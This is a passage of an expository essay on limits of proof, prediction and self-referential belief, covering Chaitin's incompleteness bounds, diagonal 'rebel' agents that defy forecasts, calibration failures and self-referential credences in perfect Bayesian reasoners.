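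The proof doesn't show that the limit L measures how strong a system is, which is a narrower claim than the one about theorems in general. It gives only an upper bound on L, which depends on the system's complexity N, the length of the shortest program that lists its theorems. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a bound of roughly N. Chaitin calculated explicit bounds for a version of the programming language LISP. In one version of his course *The Limits of Mathematics*, a system of complexity N can't prove that any particular expression has complexity above N + 735, and can't settle more than N + 2,933 digits of Ω. A system's true limit may be much lower than these bounds.

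In 1989 Michiel van Lambalgen studied the smallest L that works for a given system, which he called its characteristic constant. He argued that infinitely many theories of increasing strength between PA and set theory have the same constant. The earlier series Alice, Alice₁, Alice₂ and so on shows how this can happen. Each reasoner in the series proves something the ones before it don't, and ZFC proves everything any of them proves. Their constants therefore never go down along the series and never exceed ZFC's constant. Since the constants are whole numbers, they can go up only finitely many times without exceeding it, so from some point on all the reasoners have the same constant, although they keep getting stronger. Van Lambalgen added that nobody knew whether set theory has a larger constant than PA.

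A system can also be complex without being strong. If its only axioms record the results of a million coin tosses, its complexity is about a million bits, but it can't prove that 2 + 2 = 4.

Raatikainen's paper goes further, and argues that van Lambalgen's question about set theory and PA has no definite answer, because the constants depend on how we code programs. He measures complexity by the code number of the smallest program that prints x, instead of by the program's length. For any sound system F, he constructs a coding in which F's constant is 0:

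1. Take a program that searches F's theorems for a line of the form "K(x) > 0" and prints the x it finds.
2. Renumber the programs so that this one is number 0. (The K in its instructions has to refer to the new numbering, which takes the same kind of self-reference as Bob.)
3. If F proved "K(x) > 0" for some x, program 0 would print that x, so K(x) would be 0 and F would have proved a falsehood. So F never proves such a line.

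If F is ZFC, every weaker system also gets the constant 0 in this coding. A defender of Chaitin can reply that nobody would choose such a coding, and that the upper bound still holds within any one language. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but not of the idea that L measures strength. Even without a contrived coding, another version of *The Limits of Mathematics* replaces 735 with 1,127 and 2,933 with 3,689, though the strength of the axioms has not changed.

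Researchers have made several attempts to save the principle about theorems by changing the measure. In 2005 Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, proposed measuring a string by its complexity minus its length, and claimed that each suitable theory has a limit on this score that none of its theorems exceeds. Salehi gives a short refutation. Take a sentence S with a very high score, and consider "if ⊥, then S", where ⊥ is a contradiction. The added words increase the length by a fixed amount and lower the complexity by at most a fixed amount, so the new sentence also has a high score. But it is a tautology, so every theory proves it.

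In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) tries a new defence that builds on refinements of the theorem by Bienvenu and others. Salehi notes that Porter's version is much weaker than the original principle.

Salehi constructs a measure that satisfies it. He lists all sentences, gives the nth sentence the value 1/2^n, and defines the weight of a theory as the total value of its theorems. No theory can then prove a heavier one, and two theories have the same weight only if they have the same theorems. But we have to know what a theory proves before we can calculate its weight. Salehi shows that in ordinary logic no program can compute any measure with both properties, and he knows of no case in which anyone has used such a measure to show that something is unprovable.

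### The surprise examination

Gödel's second theorem followed from the first because Alice could prove "if I am consistent, Bob never halts". Chaitin's proof doesn't supply an explicit sentence to replace "Bob never halts". Kritchman and Raz derived the second theorem another way, using an argument that resembles the surprise exam paradox. A teacher announces that there will be an exam next week, on a day the students can't know in advance. The students reason that it can't be on Friday, since they would know by Thursday night. With Friday excluded, it can't be on Thursday either, and so on back to Monday.

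In Kritchman and Raz's proof, the number of complex numbers in a certain range plays the part of the exam day. Keep 10,100 as Alice's limit, and call a number complex if its complexity is above that. Let m be how many of the numbers from 0 to 2^10,101 are complex. There are more numbers in this range than programs of up to 10,100 bits, so Alice can prove that m is at least 1. Suppose she can also prove that she is consistent. She then reasons like this:

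1. Suppose m is exactly 1. Then every number in the range except one has a program of at most 10,100 bits.
2. Those programs halt, so I will eventually prove of each of these numbers that it isn't complex.
3. I have proved that at least one number is complex, so I will conclude that the remaining one is.
4. By Chaitin's theorem, I can't prove that of any number if I am consistent. I am consistent, so m is at least 2.

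She can now repeat the argument. If m were exactly 2, she would eventually rule out all but two numbers and conclude that those two are complex, so m is at least 3. She can continue until she has proved that m is larger than the count of numbers in the range. So if she can prove that she is consistent, she is inconsistent. The argument relies on the three derivability conditions because Alice has to reason about what she will prove.

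Kritchman and Raz then use Gödel's theorem to explain the original paradox. If "know" means "can prove from the announcement", the announcement contradicts itself. But students who can prove both that the exam is on Wednesday and that it is on Thursday don't know when it is. Kritchman and Raz therefore count students as knowing the day only if they can prove that the exam is on that day and can't prove that it is on any other. The students can then exclude Friday only if they assume that their axioms and the announcement are consistent together. They can't prove this, so they can't use the exclusion of Friday to exclude Thursday. On this account, students who believe in that consistency can rule out Friday, but the exam can be on any other day. The solution suits formal reasoners well, but it is less clear that it describes real students, who seldom think of knowledge as proof from fixed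 axioms.

### Choosing axioms at random

Coin tosses can produce complex strings even though Alice can't prove that any string is complex. Perhaps tosses could also choose PA's missing axioms, since Gödel's first theorem rules out a program that lists them but not one that tosses coins. Levin (2013), in *Forbidden Information*, notes that this works for an artificial theory. No program can complete that theory, but a program can list pairs of axioms such that choosing one at random from each pair gives a consistent and complete theory with probability 99 per cent.

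PA isn't like that. The difficulty is related to the Consistent Guessing Problem, where a guesser must match a program's answer if there is one and may give any answer otherwise. A complete extension of PA would provide such guesses. For any program P and input x, it contains either "P answers yes on x" or its negation, and if P does answer, PA proves what the answer is.

Levin's proof considers tables that give a yes or a no for each of the 2^n inputs of n bits. He gives each table a weight, which is roughly the probability that a program written by coin tosses will print it when given n. The weights add up to at most 1. He then defines a program P that goes through the inputs in order:

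1. At each input, P considers only the tables that agree with all its answers so far.
2. It looks for an answer that would contradict tables with a total weight of more than 1/2^n. If it finds one, it gives that answer.
3. Each answer rules out more than 1/2^n of the weight, so P can't answer all 2^n inputs. At some input it searches for ever.
4. At that input, the remaining tables that say yes weigh at most 1/2^n, and so do those that say no. All the tables that never contradict P therefore weigh at most 2/2^n together.

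The probability that a randomised program prints one of these tables is at most a constant times their weight. The constant depends on the program but not on n, so as n grows, the program's chance of producing even this finite part of a complete theory falls towards zero.

Levin's main theorem explains the failure in terms of information. The information that two strings share is the number of bits we save by describing them together, K(a) + K(b) − K(a, b). Levin proves that any complete set of consistent answers to n-bit questions, even one with many wrong answers, shares nearly n bits with the digits of one particular number of the same kind as Ω. We can't expect computation or randomness to create such information. A random string contains k bits of it with a probability of only about 1/2^k.

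Gödel hoped that mathematicians would keep finding new, evident axioms in a way no machine could imitate, and that these could settle every clear question. Levin's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only algorithms and chance. To rule it out, Levin adds an "Independence Postulate", under which any sequence that we can locate in the physical world with a short description has little information about any sequence we can define with a short mathematical statement. He admits this can't be proved, and compares it to the impossibility of getting power from uniform heat. Someone who thinks, as Lucas did, that minds are not machines could reject the postulate, but would then have to explain where the information comes from.

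### Predictors that nobody can prove to be good

The last result in this family is from Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which considers programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. No predictor learns every sequence that a program can generate, because for any predictor, a slightly longer program generates a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the one predicted. Legg therefore considers a weaker requirement, that a predictor learn every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate. We can call such a predictor n-strong.

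For every n, an n-strong predictor can be built using h, the number of programs of up to n bits that never stop printing. To predict the next digit, it runs all the programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough digits, then follows the first one whose output matches the sequence so far. There are only finitely many such programs, so it eventually stops following wrong ones. Writing down h takes about n bits, so this predictor is about as complex as the most complex sequences it can learn. Legg proves that no n-strong predictor can be much simpler.

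Beyond some value of n, a consistent Alice can't prove of any program that it is n-strong. The proof follows Chaitin's:

1. Suppose Alice proves "p is n-strong" for some program p. A search program reads her list until it finds the first such line, and prints the p in it. Writing n into the search program takes only a few bits.
2. With a few more instructions, the search program can run p and generate the sequence that does the opposite of whatever p predicts. If n is large enough, the whole program has fewer than n bits.
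3. So if p always makes a prediction, there is a sequence with a program of fewer than n bits that p never learns. If p sometimes fails to make a prediction, it isn't a predictor at all. Either way, p isn't n-strong.
4. Alice can check all of this, so she proves that p isn't n-strong and contradicts herself.

Legg estimates that the limit on n is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and language. He concludes that mathematics can't be used to discover very powerful prediction algorithms, or very powerful algorithms that learn from rewards, since those also have to predict.

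The theorem is narrower than this. It concerns proofs that a program is n-strong, and someone could write an n-strong predictor without having such a proof. But guessing is less likely to work here than it was with complex strings. Almost any long random string is complex, while building Legg's predictor by guessing would mean picking the right value of h from about 2^(n+1) possibilities. If the guess is too high, the predictor waits forever, and if it is too low, it may leave out a slow program.

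The sequences that make prediction so hard are also very unusual. Legg shows that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence that some program can compute fast enough to print the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps for all large n. The same holds for a computable bound that grows much faster than 2^n, so only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor.

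## The rebel: an agent that does the opposite of what is believed about it

We can call an agent a rebel if it has access to someone's belief about its next act and does the opposite. Ana reads your forecast of which door she will leave by and takes the other one. Rosser's Bob does the opposite of the first thing Alice concludes about him, and each digit of Legg's hardest sequences differs from the one predicted.

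The construction has no settled name. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), a blog post about free choice, describes a man who is "a bit of a rebel" and defies a prediction machine. In computability theory the usual term is diagonalisation, after Georg Cantor's method of building a sequence that differs from the nth sequence on a list in its nth digit. Statisticians imagine Nature as an adversary who reads the weather forecast and defies it.

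### Proofs, predictions and credences

What goes wrong for the believer depends on the kind of belief the rebel defies:

| The rebel defies | Its rule | What goes wrong for the believer |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | Search for a proof about its own act, and do the opposite of the first one it finds | The believer never reaches a conclusion |
| A computed prediction | Ask a program what it will do, and do the opposite of the answer | The program never finishes |
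| A credence | Act if and only if the credence that it acts is below 1/2 | The forecast is bad |

Rosser's Bob defies proofs, and a consistent Alice never settles whether he halts.

*Uncomputability and free will* (Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) considers a program A that takes an agent's code and an input, and is supposed to answer 1 or 0 according to what the agent will output. The paper's rebel, R, takes a code p, runs A to predict what agent p will output when given p, and outputs the other digit. When R is given its own code, it outputs the opposite of whatever A predicts, so either answer from A would be wrong. If A never gives a wrong answer, it never answers this question, and R never outputs anything.

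Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth then argue that free will, if we have it, involves something uncomputable that no machine could simulate. Their example doesn't support this, because R is a program only a few lines longer than A. An agent can therefore defeat a given predictor and still be entirely mechanical.

A coherent reasoner has a credence in every statement, whether or not a program could calculate that credence. It therefore always has a forecast of what the rebel will do, and that forecast is always poor.

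### Five assumptions that can't all be true

For yes-or-no predictions, the argument against a perfect predictor uses five assumptions:

1. The predictor gives an answer about every agent.
2. It gives the answer before the agent acts.
3. The rebel can read the answer or compute it.
4. The rebel can carry out its rule.
5. The answer is right.

The first two assumptions imply that an answer about the rebel exists before it acts. The rebel knows the answer and does the opposite, so the answer is wrong, which contradicts the fifth assumption. So at least one of the five assumptions must be false. Any four can be true together, so the argument alone doesn't determine which one to give up.

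**A predictor that doesn't answer for every agent** can still be right whenever it does answer. For example, you could hand in a blank sheet whenever you learned that the subject would read your prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* considers a similar case, in which the machine breaks down every time the researchers try to show the man its prediction, and finds this unsatisfying because nothing explains the breakdowns. With programs, the explanation is that R has to run A to get its answer, and if A is never wrong, that run can't finish.

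Some philosophers would let forecasters leave the sheet blank when they are predicting their own choices. Spohn and Levi hold that people can't assign probabilities to the acts they are still choosing between, while Joyce and Hájek think they can. But even if Spohn and Levi are right, their view doesn't justify leaving your sheet blank, because you aren't choosing Ana's door.

An answer that comes after the rebel acts can be right, because the rebel had nothing to defy. Suppose Ana leaves at six whether or not your note has arrived, and your calculation takes until seven. Your answer may be correct, but it isn't a prediction, because she has already left. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* uses this point against a paradox of Penrose's, arguing that every universal predictor is "too slow" for some tasks, and in particular for predicting itself.

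You can correctly predict what a rebel will do if it can't find out your prediction. Suppose Ana goes left out of habit when she has no forecast to defy. If you write "left" and seal it in an envelope, you will be right. The machine in the blog post is 99 per cent accurate about people who haven't seen its predictions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, similarly says that if you always do the opposite of what you are told you will do, either the predictor is inaccurate or it doesn't share its prediction with you.

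If Ana knows your method and has time to apply it, she can work out the prediction and defy it without opening the envelope. To be safe, you need a method that she can't carry out before she leaves. According to *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), this takes only slightly more computing power than she has. For example, a program that takes about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps.

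A larger predictor can also forecast a rebel together with the smaller predictor that it defies:

- It runs the smaller predictor and finds that its answer is, say, "left".
- It applies Ana's rule to that answer and concludes that she will go right.
- It writes "right", and doesn't show this to Ana.

The larger predictor is right every time, as Dan was about Alice's Bob, but only because Ana reads the smaller predictor's answer. If she reads the larger one's answer, she will defy that instead. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves a general version of this limit for any device that draws conclusions about the world, including the all-knowing "demon" that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined. Every device has something it can't infer. The proof finds it by having the device infer its own conclusion, which is like asking someone,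 "Will your answer to this question be no?" A second device may be able to infer what the first one can't. But if we add an overseer that chooses the right device for each question, the whole arrangement is itself a device, so it can't infer everything either.

If the rebel can't carry out its rule, a prediction about it may come true. When the right-hand door is stuck, Ana goes left whatever she has read, so the prediction "left" is correct. People usually deal with the grandfather paradox in this way, by saying that a time traveller who tries to kill his grandfather is bound to fail. Someone who tries to defy her own predictions might also be bound to fail, if she can't help forming a correct prediction between deciding and acting. Such a failure is much less plausible for Ana, who only has to read a note and walk through a door.

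A program like R can follow the rule without having any reasons. Whether a rational agent would ever want to follow it is disputed. The philosopher James M. Joyce has argued that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should" (or "so I shouldn't") is always fallacious. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* replies that if a man enjoys defying predictions, a prediction about him gives him a good reason to defy it.

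**If the answer can be wrong,** no further explanation is needed. The blog post accepts this outcome and suggests that it shouldn't worry us much, since the prediction affects the very thing it is about. But an effect on the outcome isn't enough to make accurate prediction impossible. There are four ways in which Ana's door could depend on a prediction that she reads:

| Ana's rule | Predictions that come true |
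|---|---|
| Go left whatever the prediction is | "Left" |
| Go right whatever the prediction is | "Right" |
| Go through the predicted door | Either one |
| Go through the other door | Neither |

Only the rebel's rule leaves the predictor without a correct answer. If an agent instead goes through whichever door is predicted, every prediction is self-fulfilling, and *Embedded Agency* observes that a powerful predictor can control such an agent by choosing which prediction to announce.

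### The squared error of a forecast

With credences, we can measure how badly the forecaster does. We count the outcome as 1 if the rebel acts and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 0.9 for an event that happens has an error of 0.1² = 0.01.

Let "act" mean that Ana goes left, which she does exactly when your credence that she will is below 0.5.

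| Your credence that she goes left | What she does | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Goes left | (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 |
| 0.5 | Goes right | (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 |
| 0.7 | Goes right | (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 |

A credence of 0.5 gives the smallest possible error, 0.25. If your credence q is below 0.5, she goes left, and the error is (1 − q)², which is more than 0.25. If q is 0.5 or more, she goes right, and the error is q², which is at least 0.25.

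Someone who assigns a credence of 0.5 to heads on each toss of a fair coin also has an error of 0.25. You know exactly how Ana will react to any note, but you can't predict her door any better than you can predict a coin toss. The bystander who has read your note can predict which door she will choose with an error of 0.

The threshold of 0.5 is the worst one for you. If Ana went left exactly when your credence was below 0.9, you could write 0.89, she would go left, and your error would be only 0.11² = 0.0121. But with any threshold between 0 and 1, you still couldn't be both certain and correct, because a credence of 1 would make her go right and a credence of 0 would make her go left.

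### A rebel that acts every day

A single bad forecast might not matter to a forecaster who learns from experience. So suppose the weather is a rebel, and it rains exactly on the days when the forecast probability of rain is below 0.5. The forecaster starts at 0.5, and then each day forecasts the fraction of previous days on which it rained.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
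| Forecast of rain | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Weather | Dry | Rain | Dry | Rain | Dry | Rain |

The forecasts on even-numbered days rise towards 0.5 but never reach it, so the pattern continues forever. The pattern is very simple, and a forecaster that predicted "rain on even-numbered days" would be right every day, as long as the weather kept responding to the original forecaster.

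The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a rebel of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which was meant to calculate how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam took Carnap to be looking for a universal learning machine. Such a machine would have to meet two conditions:

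- It detects every computable pattern. If some program generates the sequence of 0s and 1s, the probability that the machine gives to the correct next digit approaches 1.
- It is a machine, which means that a program can calculate its forecasts.

Nothing can meet both. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves this much more briefly than Putnam, using the same kind of sequence that defeats each of Legg's predictors. Each digit is chosen so that the forecaster gives it a probability of at most 0.5. If the forecaster is a program, the sequence has a computable pattern, yet the forecaster never gives the correct next digit a probability above 0.5.

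The first condition is easy to meet without the second. One way is to forecast with a weighted average of all computable forecasters' forecasts. Each forecaster starts with a positive weight, and the weights add up to no more than 1. After each digit, weight moves towards the forecasters that gave that digit a higher probability. Sterkenburg measures the result by log loss, under which a forecaster loses one bit if it gave the actual digit a probability of 1/2, two bits if it gave 1/4, and nothing if it gave 1. On any sequence, the average's total loss exceeds that of a forecaster with initial weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is ten bits, however long the sequence.

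The average has such a good record partly because no program can calculate it. A rebel with access to its forecasts would defeat it and every other forecaster too, but the resulting sequence wouldn't have a computable pattern. After a million digits, the average would have lost at least a million bits. By Sterkenburg's bound, a forecaster with weight 1/1,024 would have lost at least 999,990 bits, which is hardly better than giving both values of every digit equal odds.

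*Introspective Bayes*, a forum post, wrongly claims that a Bayesian with a prior of this general kind is contradictory even without a rebel. It considers a Bayesian whose possible worlds are all the strings that programs can output, and argues that joining all of those strings gives a string that should be in the collection but can't be. We can't join the outputs by running the programs to the end one after another, because some programs never stop. We could instead take turns among the programs and print pieces of output as they appear, but a program can do that, so the joined sequence is already in the collection. This isn't a contradiction, because an endless sequence can contain every other output, much as 0.123456789101112… contains every whole number.

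Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* shows that if any program can learn to extrapolate a given class of patterns, then so can some Bayesian restricted to computable methods. But the more powerful of these learners can't, in general, become highly confident in their predictions, however much data they see. They may end up giving the correct next digit a probability above 0.5 every time without ever approaching certainty.

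### Forecasters that are never calibrated

Forecasters can fail to detect a pattern and still be reliable in a weaker sense. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which it forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster gives probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any coherent forecaster would be calibrated whatever the weather did, but he did not rule it out.

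*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no forecasting method is calibrated for all weather. In its example, the probability of rain depends on the forecast x. It is x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x if x is more than 1/2. A forecast of 0.3 makes the probability of rain 0.8, and a forecast of 0.7 makes it 0.3. No forecast matches the probability it brings about, so the long-run frequency of rain on days with a given forecast doesn't match that forecast.

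The better-known version uses the rebel weather from the table, with no randomness. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) credits it to Oakes, while Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, credits it to Oakes and to Dawid's published comment on Oakes's paper. It rains on every day with a forecast below 0.5, so the frequency of rain on those days is more than 0.5 above the average forecast. It never rains on days with a forecast of 0.5 or more, so the frequency on those days is at least 0.5 below the average forecast. At least one of these groups contains infinitely many days, and the forecaster never becomes calibrated on that group.

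The forecaster in the table shows why we have to separate the days. Over all days together, it rains half the time and the average forecast approaches 0.5, which looks excellent. But when the forecast is exactly 0.5 it never rains, and when it is 0.49 it always does. (The argument also assumes that the weather responds to the forecast actually announced. A forecaster that picks its forecast at random, after the weather is settled, can do better.)

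The statistician Mark Schervish showed that each forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, and Belot strengthened this result with a game. Two players build a sequence by taking turns adding any finite stretch of weather. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated, and the second wants to prevent it. On each of her turns, the second player makes the weather rebel until the frequency of rain is at least 0.25 away from the average forecast, either on the days with high forecasts or on those with low ones. However long a stretch the first player adds, the second can undo its effect by rebelling for longer. She can do this on every turn, so the forecaster is never calibrated in the long run.

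When the second player can always win such a game, mathematicians call the set of sequences the first player was aiming for "meagre", meaning that it is, in one sense, negligibly small. Belot concludes that failure is typical, and finds it worrying that coherence requires forecasters to be certain of success at a task where success is rare.

Other ways of measuring how rare something is can give the opposite answer. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather and the forecaster says 0.5 every day. The forecaster will be calibrated with probability 1, even though the set of sequences on which it is calibrated is meagre. So a forecaster can accept Belot's result without expecting to fail against ordinary weather. But the result means that the forecaster's certainty of its own calibration comes from its prior, and would be misplaced if the weather were a rebel.

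### Two players who form beliefs about each other

A similar difficulty arises between two people who never act on each other's beliefs. In game theory, what a player should do can depend on what she believes about her opponent, including what he believes about her. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, ask whether a single model can include all such beliefs. They call the players Ann and Bob, renamed Rosa and Tom here to avoid confusion with Ana and the program Bob.

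A player *assumes* a statement if it is her strongest belief, the one that implies all her others. Brandenburger and Keisler show that the following is impossible:

Rosa believes that Tom assumes that Rosa believes that Tom's assumption is wrong.

To see why, we can ask whether Rosa believes that Tom's assumption is wrong. If she does, then what she thinks he assumes is true, so in her view his assumption is right. If she doesn't, then what she thinks he assumes is false, so in her view his assumption is wrong.

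The exact proof doesn't use the words "right" and "wrong". In the model, each player has a set of states, and in each state the player considers some of the other player's states possible and rules out the rest. A player believes a statement if it holds in all the states she considers possible. She assumes it if she also considers possible every state in which it holds.

A state of Rosa's is *hidden* if Tom rules it out in every state of his that she considers possible when she is in it. Suppose that in some state r, Rosa believes that Tom assumes that her state is hidden. Then in every state of Tom's that she considers possible at r, he considers exactly the hidden states possible.

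- **If r is hidden**, take any state of Tom's that Rosa considers possible in r. In that state he rules out r, by the definition of "hidden". But he considers every hidden state possible, and r is one of them.
- **If r isn't hidden**, then in r Rosa considers possible some state in which Tom considers r possible. But in that state he considers only hidden states possible.

Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such state r.

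Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete for a language if each player can assume any statement in the language that is true of the other player in at least one state. They prove that no model is complete for its own first-order language, which can combine statements about the players' beliefs using "not", "and", "every" and "some". There is always a statement, which can be as simple as "Tom rules out nothing", that one player could think about but never assume.

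Counting explains this for finite models. Suppose Tom has two states. Rosa might consider the first, the second or both possible, so she needs three states to cover these sets. Tom then needs seven states to cover every possible set of hers, Rosa needs 127 to cover his, and so on without end. The argument about hidden states rules out infinite models, which counting doesn't, because an infinite model can have as many states as there are statements in the language.

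The contradiction disappears if we ask for slightly less. In some models, the players can believe every possible statement about each other, if we don't also require that they can assume it. In others, Rosa can assume everything about Tom but Tom can't do the same for her, as when he has two states and she has three. Some infinite models are complete if we remove "not" from the language but keep "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes". Without "not", nobody can define a hidden state, just as nobody could write the rule for a rebel without a way to say "the opposite".

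Brandenburger and Keisler point out that two explanations of backward induction, in which players reason from the last move of a game to the first, require complete models. Both therefore have to restrict what the players can say about each other.

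## Whether a perfect Bayesian can be defined when a rebel exists

A rebel makes every forecast of its next act a poor one. That doesn't show that the forecaster is irrational, since nobody can predict a fair coin either. But a rebel sentence creates a worse problem, because it makes some of the things we expect of a perfect Bayesian contradict each other. The word "perfect" covers at least six demands:

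| Demand | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Coherence | The credences obey the probability axioms, and logically equivalent sentences get the same credence. |
| Certainty of theorems | Every theorem of PA gets credence 1. |
| Certainty of truths | Every true sentence of arithmetic gets credence 1. |
| Computability | A program can calculate each credence to any precision we ask for. |
| Introspection | The reasoner is certain of what its own credences are. |
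| Accuracy | No other credences the reasoner could have adopted would have been closer to the truth. |

### Coherence against introspection

Let R be a rebel sentence for some reasoner, true exactly when the reasoner's credence in R is below 1/2. If the language has a predicate for sentences in which the reasoner's credence is below 1/2, the diagonal lemma supplies R, and PA proves the equivalence. This is why *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) treats probability as a predicate of sentences rather than an operator. Suppose the reasoner is coherent, certain of PA's theorems and introspective, and let q be its credence in R.

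- **If q is below 1/2**, the reasoner is certain that it is. It is also certain that R is equivalent to this, so its credence in R is 1, which is not below 1/2.
- **If q is 1/2 or more**, the reasoner is certain that its credence in R is not below 1/2. So it is certain that R is false, and its credence in R is 0, which is below 1/2.

No value of q is left. Campbell-Moore (2016) proves this in *Self-Referential Probability* and notes that the philosopher Michael Caie, among others, had already discussed the conflict. The proof assumes nothing about how the reasoner arrives at its credences, so unlimited computing power doesn't help.

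Self-reference alone doesn't cause the contradiction. Campbell-Moore describes a yoga student who can do a handstand if and only if her credence that she can is at least 1/2. If she is coherent and introspective, she can be certain she will manage it or certain she won't, and she will be right either way. Her belief about herself comes true, as does Alice's belief about the program Eve, which halts if Alice believes it will, whereas R makes such beliefs false.

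We could try to ban sentences like R from the language, but Campbell-Moore argues that this would also exclude many ordinary remarks. Suppose Smith, a candidate for prime minister, says that he has little confidence in today's remarks by whoever wins the election. His remark is an ordinary comment on a rival if he loses but refers to itself if he wins, and the wording doesn't show which.

### Ways out for Ana's forecaster

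The contradiction arises only if the reasoner is certain that R is equivalent to a claim about its own credence. PA proves this equivalence for R, but no theorem establishes that Ana will defy your note tomorrow. You might therefore keep both coherence and introspection by doubting that she will.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can’t Believe I’m Stupid*, take this approach to anti-experts, people whose opinions on some subject tend to be wrong. They prove limits on how far you can reasonably regard yourself as mistaken about a subject. A limit of this kind is easy to work out for Ana:

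1. Suppose your credence that she goes left is 0.3, and you know that it is. Then she defies you if she goes left, so your credence that she will defy you is also 0.3.
2. Suppose your credence is 0.7. Then she defies you if she goes right, and your credence in that is 0.3 again.
3. The highest credence you can have that she will defy you is 0.5, which you reach by giving each door 0.5.

So even if Ana has defied you on a thousand mornings, you can't think it more likely than not that she will do so today. This looks like a refusal to learn from experience. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, denies that it is always irrational for agents like us to regard ourselves as anti-experts, and describes cases in which doing so makes people more rational. As Campbell-Moore points out, doubting the equivalence isn't an option for R, because anyone who is certain of basic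 arithmetic has to accept it.

Reaber's *Rational Feedback* gives a general condition for these cases. Let f(c) be the chance that an event happens if your credence in it is c. If you know both f and your own credence, a rational credence must satisfy f(c) = c. Otherwise your credence would differ from what you know the chance to be. For Ana going left, f(c) is 1 when c is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so no credence satisfies the condition.

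Reaber considers several arguments that such a dilemma can't arise, and rejects them:

- Your credence may be too vague for there to be a fact about whether it is below 0.5. But Ana's rule could cover the borderline cases too, for example by sending her right in all of them.
- Your credence might be a range of numbers. The range from 0 to 1 always contains the true chance. But if it is ever irrational to be as imprecise as that, it is irrational when you know exactly what the chance is.
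- If no credence is rational, perhaps our standards are too strict. But a laxer standard would have to let you depart from chances you know, break the probability axioms or ignore evidence about how your credence affects Ana. You would still be in the same odd position, and we would merely have stopped calling it irrational.
- Perhaps you should get c as close to f(c) as you can. But there may be no closest value. If f(0) is 1/2 and f(c) is c/2 for every other c, then smaller and smaller positive credences get closer and closer to the chance, but 0 itself misses it by 1/2.

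He has more sympathy for an argument that people like us never face the dilemma. Anyone who reads your mind will do it inexactly, so a tiny change in your credence can make only a tiny difference to the chance. That makes f continuous, which guarantees a value c with f(c) = c. Suppose Ana has to guess your credence from your expression, and her chance of going left falls steadily from 1 when your credence is 0.45 to 0 when it is 0.55. At 0.5 the chance is 0.5, so a credence of 0.5 is stable. Reaber notes that this works only if you are sure that her reading is inexact. The argument doesn't apply to R, because its threshold is exact by definition.

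### Three coherent reasoners

Giving up introspection removes the contradiction. Philosophers have often defended introspection by arguing that people who don't know their own beliefs are incoherent or will accept bets that are certain to lose money. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that even gross ignorance of one's own beliefs need not lead to a sure loss. If she is right, a reasoner could do without introspection and still bet rationally.

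Three reasoners show how the other demands on arithmetical beliefs fit together. All of them are coherent.

| Reasoner | Certain of PA's theorems | Certain of all arithmetical truths | Computable | Definable in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-number | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coin-tossing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| All-knowing | Yes | Yes | No | No |

**The one-number reasoner** is certain that 0 is the only number. In that world, "every number" and "some number" both refer only to 0, so a program can check whether any sentence is true. The reasoner gives credence 1 to sentences true in that world and 0 to the rest. It is coherent and easy to compute, but it is certain that 0 = 1.

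**The coin-tossing reasoner** gets its credences from a process that goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order and builds up a theory, starting from PA:

1. If the theory so far proves the next sentence, add it.
2. If the theory so far proves its negation, add the negation.
3. If it proves neither, toss a fair coin to decide which to add.

The reasoner's credence in a sentence is the probability that the process adds it to the theory. If PA is consistent, every theory the process can produce is consistent and, for each sentence, contains either it or its negation. Each theory contains all logical truths and theorems of PA, and at most one of any two sentences that can't both be true. The reasoner's credences are therefore coherent, and it gives PA's theorems probability 1.

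No program can carry out this process, because step 3 requires knowing that there is no proof either way, but we can describe it in arithmetic. Deciding the first n sentences takes at most n tosses, so there are only finitely many outcomes, and we can use PA's provability predicate to express which sentences need a toss. We can therefore write "the credence in the sentence with code y is below 1/2" as a formula of arithmetic, so this reasoner has a rebel sentence R.

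If PA is sound, it doesn't settle R. If PA proved R, the credence in R would be 1, which would make R false. If PA refuted R, the credence would be 0, which would make R true. Suppose R comes first in the order, which is possible by the diagonal lemma. The first toss then decides R, so its credence is exactly 1/2 and R is false. Because the reasoner is coherent, it also gives credence 1/2 to "my credence in R is below 1/2", so it doesn't know what its credence in R is.

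The Bayesian is no better informed with any other order. It always gives R the same credence as the claim "my credence in R is below 1/2", so its credence in that claim is below 1/2 exactly when the claim is true.

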